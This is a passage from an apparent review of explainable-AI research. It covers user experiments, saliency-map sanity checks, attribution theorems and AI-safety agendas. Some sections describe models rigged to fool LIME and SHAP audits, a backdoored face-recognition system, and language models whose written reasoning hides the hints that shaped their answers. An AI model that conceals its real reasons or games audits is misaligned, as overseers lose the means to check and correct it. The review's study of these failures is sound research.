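Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, took a much narrower view. They examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods, and declared fairness, safety, causality, ethical decision-making and privacy out of scope. They judged explanations by 12 properties of the explanations themselves, such as correctness and compactness. This separation makes sense, because an accurate explanation is good even if the model it explains is unfair. But it leaves open whether explanations help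 with the problems people cite when they ask for them, and the answer differs by problem.

Explanations are helpful for fairness but often unnecessary. ProPublica did not know the COMPAS formula but could still measure how scores differed between Black and white defendants. Jacovi and colleagues suggest showing that a model performs equally well for large groups of each race, to build trust that it does not discriminate. An explanation becomes useful once such a test has found a difference, since it may show that the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. Explanations can also mislead by making a system seem fairer without changing how it treats anyone. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) lists fairness among five effects of explanations in 58 user-centred studies, but it reviewed users' perceptions.

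Explanations are most clearly needed for accountability, because people cannot properly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. But much of accountability consists of other things. A refused applicant who knows the reason, for example, still needs somebody with the power to reverse the decision. Jacovi and colleagues matched the requirements in the EU guidelines to existing explanation methods and analyses. Under accountability, they listed none for auditing a system, reporting its harms or giving people redress. Gerlings and colleagues cite Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's argument that transparency is not enough to hold algorithms accountable.

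An explanation of a model can suggest a causal relationship worth investigating, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say, but it cannot establish one on its own, because the model has learned only correlations. In the pneumonia project, doctors had to supply the cause behind the asthma rule. A randomised trial can establish a cause without using a model.

Engineers don't need explanations to measure robustness either. They can alter inputs slightly and count how often the answer changes, though explanations may help show which alterations matter. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also note that trustworthy interpretations depend on robustness, since an unstable model should not be a source of them.

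Explanations are largely irrelevant to protecting privacy, which depends mainly on what data an organisation collects and who can see it. They can reveal that a model has stored personal information, but they can also reveal that information to outsiders. This may be one reason only one work in the survey's table pursued privacy as a goal.

The nine goals include neither safety nor accountability. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that explanations help with safety when builders cannot fully specify what they want. But thorough testing can make explanations unnecessary even when lives are at stake, as with the aircraft collision-avoidance systems mentioned in *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023).

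### A transparent model of apartment prices

Only one in five of the papers that Nauta and colleagues examined tested its explanations on users. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the larger experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

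The model was a weighted sum. Some participants saw a version with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Only some participants could see the formula. Everyone saw the same apartments, which the researchers chose so that the two versions gave the same rounded predictions, with one exception near the end. Differences in behaviour therefore came from the presentation.

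In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were chosen to make the model err. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not adjust for the odd layout, so its predictions were much too high.

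People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so the formula passed a common test of interpretability. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its formula hidden. Both groups would have done better if they had simply followed the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula corrected the model's error less than people who could not.

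The first group also reported more confidence in the model than the second, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but did not rely on it more. The failure to correct the error recurred in the second experiment, where 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels, but the gap in confidence did not clearly recur.

A third experiment, with 1,000 people, had them estimate every price before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards a recommendation:

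weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. In this experiment, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the errors.

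The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartments, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look. They tested this on another 800 people, some of whom saw a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the errors less when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when there was one. Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that distraction was at least part of the problem.

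The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed a third bathroom without help. The researchers, who had time to study the model, could see from its formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they used this to design the traps. The same transparency hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment.

### When the person and the AI are equally good

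Many earlier studies had reported that explanations make people's decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in all eight such studies it examined, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0% and people helped by the AI 74.6%. When the AI does better alone, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

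Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Their AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants judging reviews earned bonuses only for accuracy above 90%, so they could not earn them by copying the AI.

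Some participants worked alone. The rest saw the AI's recommendation and the percentage chance that it was right, and some of them also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted words that LIME had picked out as influential or phrases that a researcher had chosen. For logic questions, they were short written arguments adapted from a test preparation book. Each group had about 100 people.

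On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, they were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Phrases the researchers picked by hand did not significantly improve on LIME's, so the quality of the highlights was probably not the main problem.

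On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out in the averages. The example of the loan officers shows the same pattern. This result conflicts with DARPA's summary of its own programme, which reported that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. The results on book reviews fit DARPA's account better, because the highlights there improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were easy for people to spot anyway.

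They also tried a version that highlighted the evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed less often with these uncertain recommendations. But this could make them more accurate only if they then found the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations can reduce overreliance when people have a reason to use them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many will skip both and accept the AI's answer.

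They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often people accepted wrong answers depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. In some conditions, explanations reduced this overreliance.

Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations because finding the way out of a large one is slow, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it goes through a wall. A loan officer can't check a recommendation this way. Even if the reasons for it are clear and faithful, she won't know for years whether the applicant repays. Reducing overreliance is also only half of appropriate reliance, because people must keep following the AI when it is right.

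### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It put the results on a common scale by expressing differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted ones. But the combination did worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

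Neither result differed significantly between experiments that included explanations and those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention and look at other factors, such as how people and AI divide the work. They compared experiments that also differed in many other ways, so their comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that gives explanations to some participants and not others. Their finding agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found in an experiment of that kind.

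When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With the same design, the figures for fake hotel reviews were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, appropriate reliance depends partly on what people already know, and explanations can only supplement that knowledge.

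In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second analysis, this time of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro et al. (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. The averages were similar to those in the first analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse by 0.35 than the better of people alone and AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people working alone.

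That might mean that explanations from language models are more useful than highlighted words. When a chatbot explains its answer to a medical question, it may supply facts the doctor did not know, which can help her even if they reveal nothing about how the model works. But explanations would also produce this result if they merely made people accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were. The paper reports no matching effect when the comparison is with the better of the person and the AI, where an improvement would be stronger evidence that people relied on the AI appropriately. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and warn that it does not establish a cause.

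### Why reported trust gives a different answer

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The correlation is statistically significant but weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust, and results differed considerably between studies. Other factors can easily matter more than an explanation. In one study they describe, residents of a Viennese district used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of its calculations, but trusted it mostly because researchers, rather than a company, had built it.

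So explanations are associated with slightly more trust, but the experiments on decisions show little or no consistent improvement in reliance. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, which usually ask for an opinion of a system as a whole. Appropriate reliance depends on telling a system's good advice from its bad advice in each case. When the loan officers in the example were given reasons, they followed 99% of good recommendations, up from 95%, and 90% of bad ones, up from 60%. Their overall trust rose because they had become much worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

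What people say can also differ from what they do, as it did in the first experiment on apartment prices. And if a questionnaire scores more trust as a better result, an explanation gets no credit for exposing a bad system. The students who stopped trusting the husky classifier after seeing LIME's explanations would count against explainability in a correlation between explainability and trust.

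## Tests of explanation methods and the case against requiring explanations

The experiments on trust measured how people respond to explanations, but most could not show whether the explanations described the model accurately. From 2018 a series of papers tested this directly, and several popular methods did badly. Some critics concluded that organisations should use simpler models instead of explaining opaque ones. Others argued that many uses of AI need no explanation.

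### Scrambling a trained network

A saliency map for a photograph of a bird usually highlights the bird. This doesn't by itself show how the network recognised it, because a program that only traces outlines would highlight the bird too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in a picture without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

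They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and redrew the map after each step. A scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. This network can memorise its training pictures but can only guess at the labels of new ones. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they cannot explain how pictures relate to labels.

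| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight regions | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the two previous maps together | Failed |
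| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies by the pixel's value | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, the bird stayed visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the values did not keep their signs, so pixels that had counted towards the label could now count against it. Both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are random. Many saliency maps leave out the signs, and a viewer would have noticed little difference in such a map.

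The failures matter most in fields like medicine, where a plausible picture can reassure people. If a map does not change after someone randomly assigns the diagnoses to the scans, it did not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some methods may have failed because of the images used in the tests. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit on a blank background. Even an untrained network may respond more to the digit than to the background, so a faithful map could highlight the digit both before and after the network's weights are scrambled.

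They designed tasks in which the right map would have to change with training. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. This does not help people working with ordinary photographs, who may still be unable to tell a trained network's map from a random network's.

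Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, maps do better on the test the more they change, and pure noise changes as much as anything can, so plain gradient maps are helped by being noisy. Second, scrambling the layers nearest the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark however much the later layers change.

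Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, which covers the pixels a map ranks highest and records how the network's output changes. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test, the reverse of the earlier result. Occlusion has its own weakness, because partly covered pictures are unlike the network's training data. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to reduce this problem.

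These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test alone. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise points out that failing one task does not prove that a method ignores the model in general. But nobody in this dispute defended judging a map by how it looks, the practice Adebayo and colleagues had set out to discredit. The test is still in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity.

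### When explanations disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who did this, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it making refusal less likely.

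Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways. Suppose one method lists an applicant's missed payment, repayments and income as the top three factors, in that order, and another lists repayments, missed payment and savings. The lists share two of three factors, so their feature agreement is 0.67. No factor has the same rank in both, so their rank agreement is zero.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on their top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the pieces of the image being scored. LIME and SHAP scored large patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

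In a second study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. A third of their reasons were about the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar.

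Choosing explanations by intuition is the most worrying of these habits, because people who pick the explanation that fits what they already believe are unlikely to find out that a model has learned something strange. On the pneumonia project, they might have dismissed the explanation that mentioned asthma.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things, as the gradient, LIME and SHAP did for one applicant's savings. The remedy in such cases is to decide what to measure before choosing a method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another remedy, training models so that different methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

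### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a positive SHAP value for an applicant's savings is not enough to conclude that saving more would help her. The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some comparison data. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's number depends only on that input's effect.

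Suppose the applicant has £2,000 in savings, while half of the other borrowers have none and half have £5,000. The table shows how much three possible models would add to her score at different levels of savings.

| Model | £0 | £1,500 | £2,000 | £2,500 | £5,000 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
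| C | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Her savings add 0.10 to her score, and the SHAP value is that amount minus the average for other borrowers. Models A and B produce the same SHAP value, but saving another £500 would raise her score under A and lower it under B. Models A and C would give her the same score if she saved a little more or less, but their SHAP values have opposite signs because C scores people with no savings differently.

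The theorem says that this can always happen. For any behaviour near the applicant and any SHAP value, some model has both. Now imagine a rule that uses only the SHAP value to decide whether saving more would help. Its sensitivity is how reliably it recognises models in which saving helps, and its specificity is how reliably it recognises the others, each measured on the model where it does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

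specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can improve on that trade-off.

The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The model could have almost any shape away from the applicant. This holds for neural networks of reasonable size but not for linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.
- Some of the comparison data lie outside the range of changes she is considering.
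- She knows nothing else about the model. If the bank had guaranteed that extra savings never lower a score, she could rule out model B, but the guarantee would have told her this, and the SHAP value would have added nothing.

The result also concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to change an input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

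Their alternative is to query the model directly. Running it with savings of £1,500 and £2,500 would distinguish A from B. But this requires access to the model and a specific question, and many people who want an explanation have neither.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof of a limit on ranking inputs by their importance to a model when some inputs carry much the same information. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for instance, are strongly correlated in lending data. If a bank trains its model twice from different random starting points, one version may rely more on income and the other more on the ratio, with equal accuracy. A ranking must then change between the versions, be wrong about one of them, or leave open which input matters more.

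The problem appears to be common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 versions of the model and reporting a tie when the data cannot establish which of two inputs ranks higher.

This solution has a drawback for a refused applicant, because US law requires a lender to give the reasons it actually used, and an average over 25 models does not describe the one that refused her. SHAP may also have described that model correctly. If so, the instability comes from the bank's choice of model, since an equally accurate one might have refused her mainly for another reason, or accepted her. An explanation of a single model does not show this.

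Smaller changes can also make SHAP's explanations unstable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that SHAP has several stability properties only under restrictive conditions, one of which is that the model is smooth. Decision trees, which lenders often use, are not smooth because their outputs jump at thresholds.

### Explanations that a company can manipulate

The theorems concern unintended errors, but a company can also deliberately build a model that produces misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a case, many of which don't resemble any real person's data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected such copies. The models discriminated by race or sex on realistic cases but used a harmless input for the copies, so the explanations often named the harmless input.

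Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, cite this as an example of "fairwashing", or giving a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They also describe risks from honest explanations. Feature attributions can make it easier for an attacker to work out whether a person's record was in the training data, and counterfactual explanations can help a competitor copy the model. A regulator can reduce fairwashing by auditing decisions about real applicants, which reflect the model's true behaviour. The privacy risks are harder to avoid because they come from releasing accurate information.

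### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argued in 2018 that people should stop using opaque models for important decisions because explanations of them are unreliable, and she published a revised version in a journal the following year. Her central point is that any explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the model.

She added that a correct explanation can still give too little detail. A saliency map shows which part of a picture a network uses, but not how the network uses it. In one of her examples, the map that supposedly explains why a picture is classified as a husky is almost the same as the map for why it might be classified as a flute.

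Opaque models are also hard to use well in human decisions. The COMPAS score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must combine the two themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, which a visible formula would make obvious. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors, so if staff make errors in 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

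She proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The weaker rule is attractive because it would produce evidence on the most disputed point, whether interpretability reduces accuracy.

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning. The earlier results on pneumonia and home loans support her, and so does her work on New York City's electrical grid. In that work, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed set of records varied by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data, which would have been hard with an opaque model.

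She also argues that when many models fit the same data almost equally well, as Breiman had observed, at least one of them is probably simple enough for people to understand. Having many such models also causes the unstable rankings that Caraker and colleagues describe.

Finding the simple model can be difficult. One of Rudin's methods searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

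With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is added only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches can take too long to be practical, although her group's program solved one for the Florida data on defendants in under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, confirms that models built to be as short as possible take significantly longer to train. The best performers at predicting numbers included a descendant of the additive model that Caruana's group used for pneumonia.

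Simple models can be less accurate when inputs interact, because an additive model misses effects that appear only when several inputs combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but perform worse when complicated interactions dominate. It adds that boosted decision trees generally beat deep networks on tabular data. A fair test of Rudin's claim should compare interpretable models with boosted trees, because neural networks may be a weak baseline.

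Her argument has much less force for language models. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can summarise a medical record or answer a customer's letter, so a rule against using black boxes where an equally good interpretable model exists would not apply to these tasks. Her argument would still affect how organisations use language models. A bank could have one extract an applicant's income and debts from her documents, then apply its five written rules to those figures. Staff could check the figures against the documents, and the bank could explain a refusal without explaining the language model. This works only when people can write good rules for the final decision.

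### How the field checks its own work

Researchers who propose explanation methods often do little to test them. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers published at leading conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found that one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look reasonable. Researchers can choose examples that make their method look good. Even when an example produces a strange explanation, the fault could lie with either the method or the model it is explaining.

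One in five of those papers tested explanations on users. Ashley Suh and colleagues reached a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers that used words related to explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, included one.

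The two figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Suh and colleagues included any paper that matched their keywords, such as a medical study that runs SHAP on its model and proposes nothing new. Their search also probably missed some user studies, since one in five of the 312 papers in the other count is about 60, and those came from only twelve conferences before 2021. The share of papers that should have tested explanations on people and did not is therefore well below 99%, but it is high by both counts.

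More user studies would solve only part of the problem. Nauta and colleagues report that some researchers worry such studies favour simple explanations that match what people expect, even if another explanation describes the model better. Users can tell researchers whether an explanation helps them with a task, but they usually cannot tell whether it is faithful to the model. Testing that requires experiments on the model.

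### The case for doing without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required explanations of how treatments work before using them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Many treatments backed by convincing theories have also turned out to be useless or harmful. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its decisions can be explained, some patients will be wrongly diagnosed for the sake of an explanation that may be false. London would rather test carefully how well a system performs the task that doctors will use it for.

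The strongest argument against a general requirement is that trials are a better safeguard than explanations. Even in the pneumonia case, a trial of the neural network's intended use could have exposed the problem. The network was accurate for patients under existing care, but the project wanted to use it to decide who should get that care.

But some patients might have died in the trial, whereas the doctors found the asthma rule by reading it, at no risk to anyone. A model's performance may also change when a new hospital starts to use it, even though a drug would stay the same. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. Its test results could have been excellent until a hospital bought new equipment. Even if London is right that explanation should not replace testing, it is useful because it can suggest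 which tests to run.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned whether there is a "black box problem". She argued that interpretability has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. Treating interpretability as the problem hides other solutions, such as comparing a lender's decisions across groups to look for discrimination.

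Krishnan is right about many uses, and her advice to begin with the purpose resembles that of Lipton and of Bilodeau and colleagues, who give other reasons for it. Her approach works less well when the purpose is to contest a decision. An applicant cannot learn from statistics about groups that the bank recorded somebody else's missed payment as hers. Krishnan's argument also assumes that people can say in advance what they are worried about, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim argued for explanation because people often cannot.

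A third argument, made by John Zerilli and colleagues in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), is that critics hold AI to a stricter standard than they do people. A judge or loan officer can give reasons, but nobody can inspect the brain processes behind them, and the stated reasons may be wrong. The paper concludes that algorithms should give the kind of reasons we accept from people, and that demanding a full account of their inner workings goes too far.

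Other philosophers, including Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, have defended a double standard for people and models in some situations. One reason for a double standard is scale, since a prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants at one branch, but a bad model can repeat the same error at every branch. Colleagues can also question an officer about a case, and they have a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong.

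A better reason to hold models to a stricter standard than people is that models can meet it. A bank can easily have a model judge the same loan applicant a thousand times, changing one fact each time, whereas a loan officer would remember the earlier attempts. The comparison with people is therefore a good argument against demanding a complete account of every calculation, but it does little to justify accepting a model's stated reasons without checking them.

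### A language model's account of its own answer

Language models give reasons as fluently as people do, and users can easily mistake these reasons for a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether they are. They showed models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on one set of tasks. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

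*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, found that models that write long reasoning before they answer did somewhat better. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the model had evidently used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

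Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may no longer hold. The hints also made the reasoning unnecessary, because the model could copy the answer. When a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, a model is more likely to rely on the steps it writes, which is one reason safety researchers read them.

An explanation can be wrong even if it sounds like an honest description of a method. Another team at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned separately how to do it. Like the reconstructed explanations that Wick and Thompson proposed in 1989, this one justified the answer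 without describing how the system found it.

Some evidence suggests that models can do better. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between things such as flats or loans using randomly chosen weights for each attribute, without telling the models the weights. Asked afterwards how much each attribute mattered, the models gave reasonably accurate answers, and further training made them more accurate, including about choices the researchers had not trained them to make. The researchers could check the answers because they had set the weights themselves, but nobody has a list of weights for the preferences a model picks up in ordinary training.

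Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own answer by changing details in the question. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues changed one element of a question at a time and compared its effect on the answer with the influence the model's explanation attributed to it. Some explanations left out the influence of a person's identity on answers to questions designed to reveal social bias, and some misstated which evidence had affected answers to medical questions.

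A bank could run the same check on a language model that recommends loans, for example by changing only the applicant's postcode. But the check covers only the facts someone thinks to change. The pneumonia researchers would have had little reason to test whether having asthma made a patient look safer, because every doctor on the project believed asthma made pneumonia more dangerous.

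## Interpretability in research on AI safety, 2015 to 2026

From about 2015, researchers worried about powerful AI developed a second reason for looking inside models, which was to help developers find hidden faults before a model did any damage. This had little to do with refused applicants or sceptical doctors. A bank has to suspect that a language model's answer depends on an applicant's postcode before it can check. Companies that build general-purpose models face this difficulty on a much larger scale, because nobody can list everything such a model might do.

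*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a hidden fault. Somebody tampers with the facial recognition system at the entrance to a building so that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The system works correctly for everybody else, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the problem. The kind of explanation that a loan applicant wants would not expose it either, because a visitor who was turned away could get a faithful account of her own case that did not mention the jewellery.

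Developers also need explanations to cover behaviour that has not happened yet. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote that people keep discovering unknown and sometimes harmful abilities in large models, even years after training. They hoped that reverse-engineering a model's computations would explain known problems, reveal new ones and perhaps help anticipate the problems of future models (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

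### Interpretability in lists of safety problems

Early safety agendas did not give interpretability a prominent place. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out an agenda that first appeared in 2015 alongside an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They divided computer science research on robust AI into four parts:

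- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its requirements does not also behave in unwanted ways. A robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of collecting as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.
- Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
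- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

Their hopes for verification rested partly on systems made of separate components, whose guarantees engineers could combine. Trained neural networks have no such components, and by 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues were writing that the networks' "inscrutable weights" and lack of modules made errors hard to locate. Reverse engineering a network is partly an attempt to find working parts that nobody designed.

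*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, used a household cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, including harmful side effects and systems that exploit flaws in their goals. It mentioned transparency only as a related topic, although Amodei and Olah later became two of the best-known advocates of interpretability.

Later lists had different purposes. In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote a research agenda on preventing AI from causing human extinction. In 2023, Jiaming Ji and colleagues surveyed research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* appeared in 2024, as did a review by Usman Anwar and colleagues of unsolved problems with language models. The Singapore Consensus (2025) came out of a conference of researchers from several countries.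 The International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached its second edition in February 2026.

| List | Place of interpretability |
|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | None of the four headings for robust AI |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Outside the five problems, as a related topic |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | "Transparency and explainability" is the first of 29 research directions |
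| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | None of the four areas; the closest topic is finding hidden functions, under monitoring |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | One of four objectives for an aligned system |
| *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, 2024 | Part of monitoring, within one of the ten problems |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | One of 18 challenges: the tools are missing or unfaithful |
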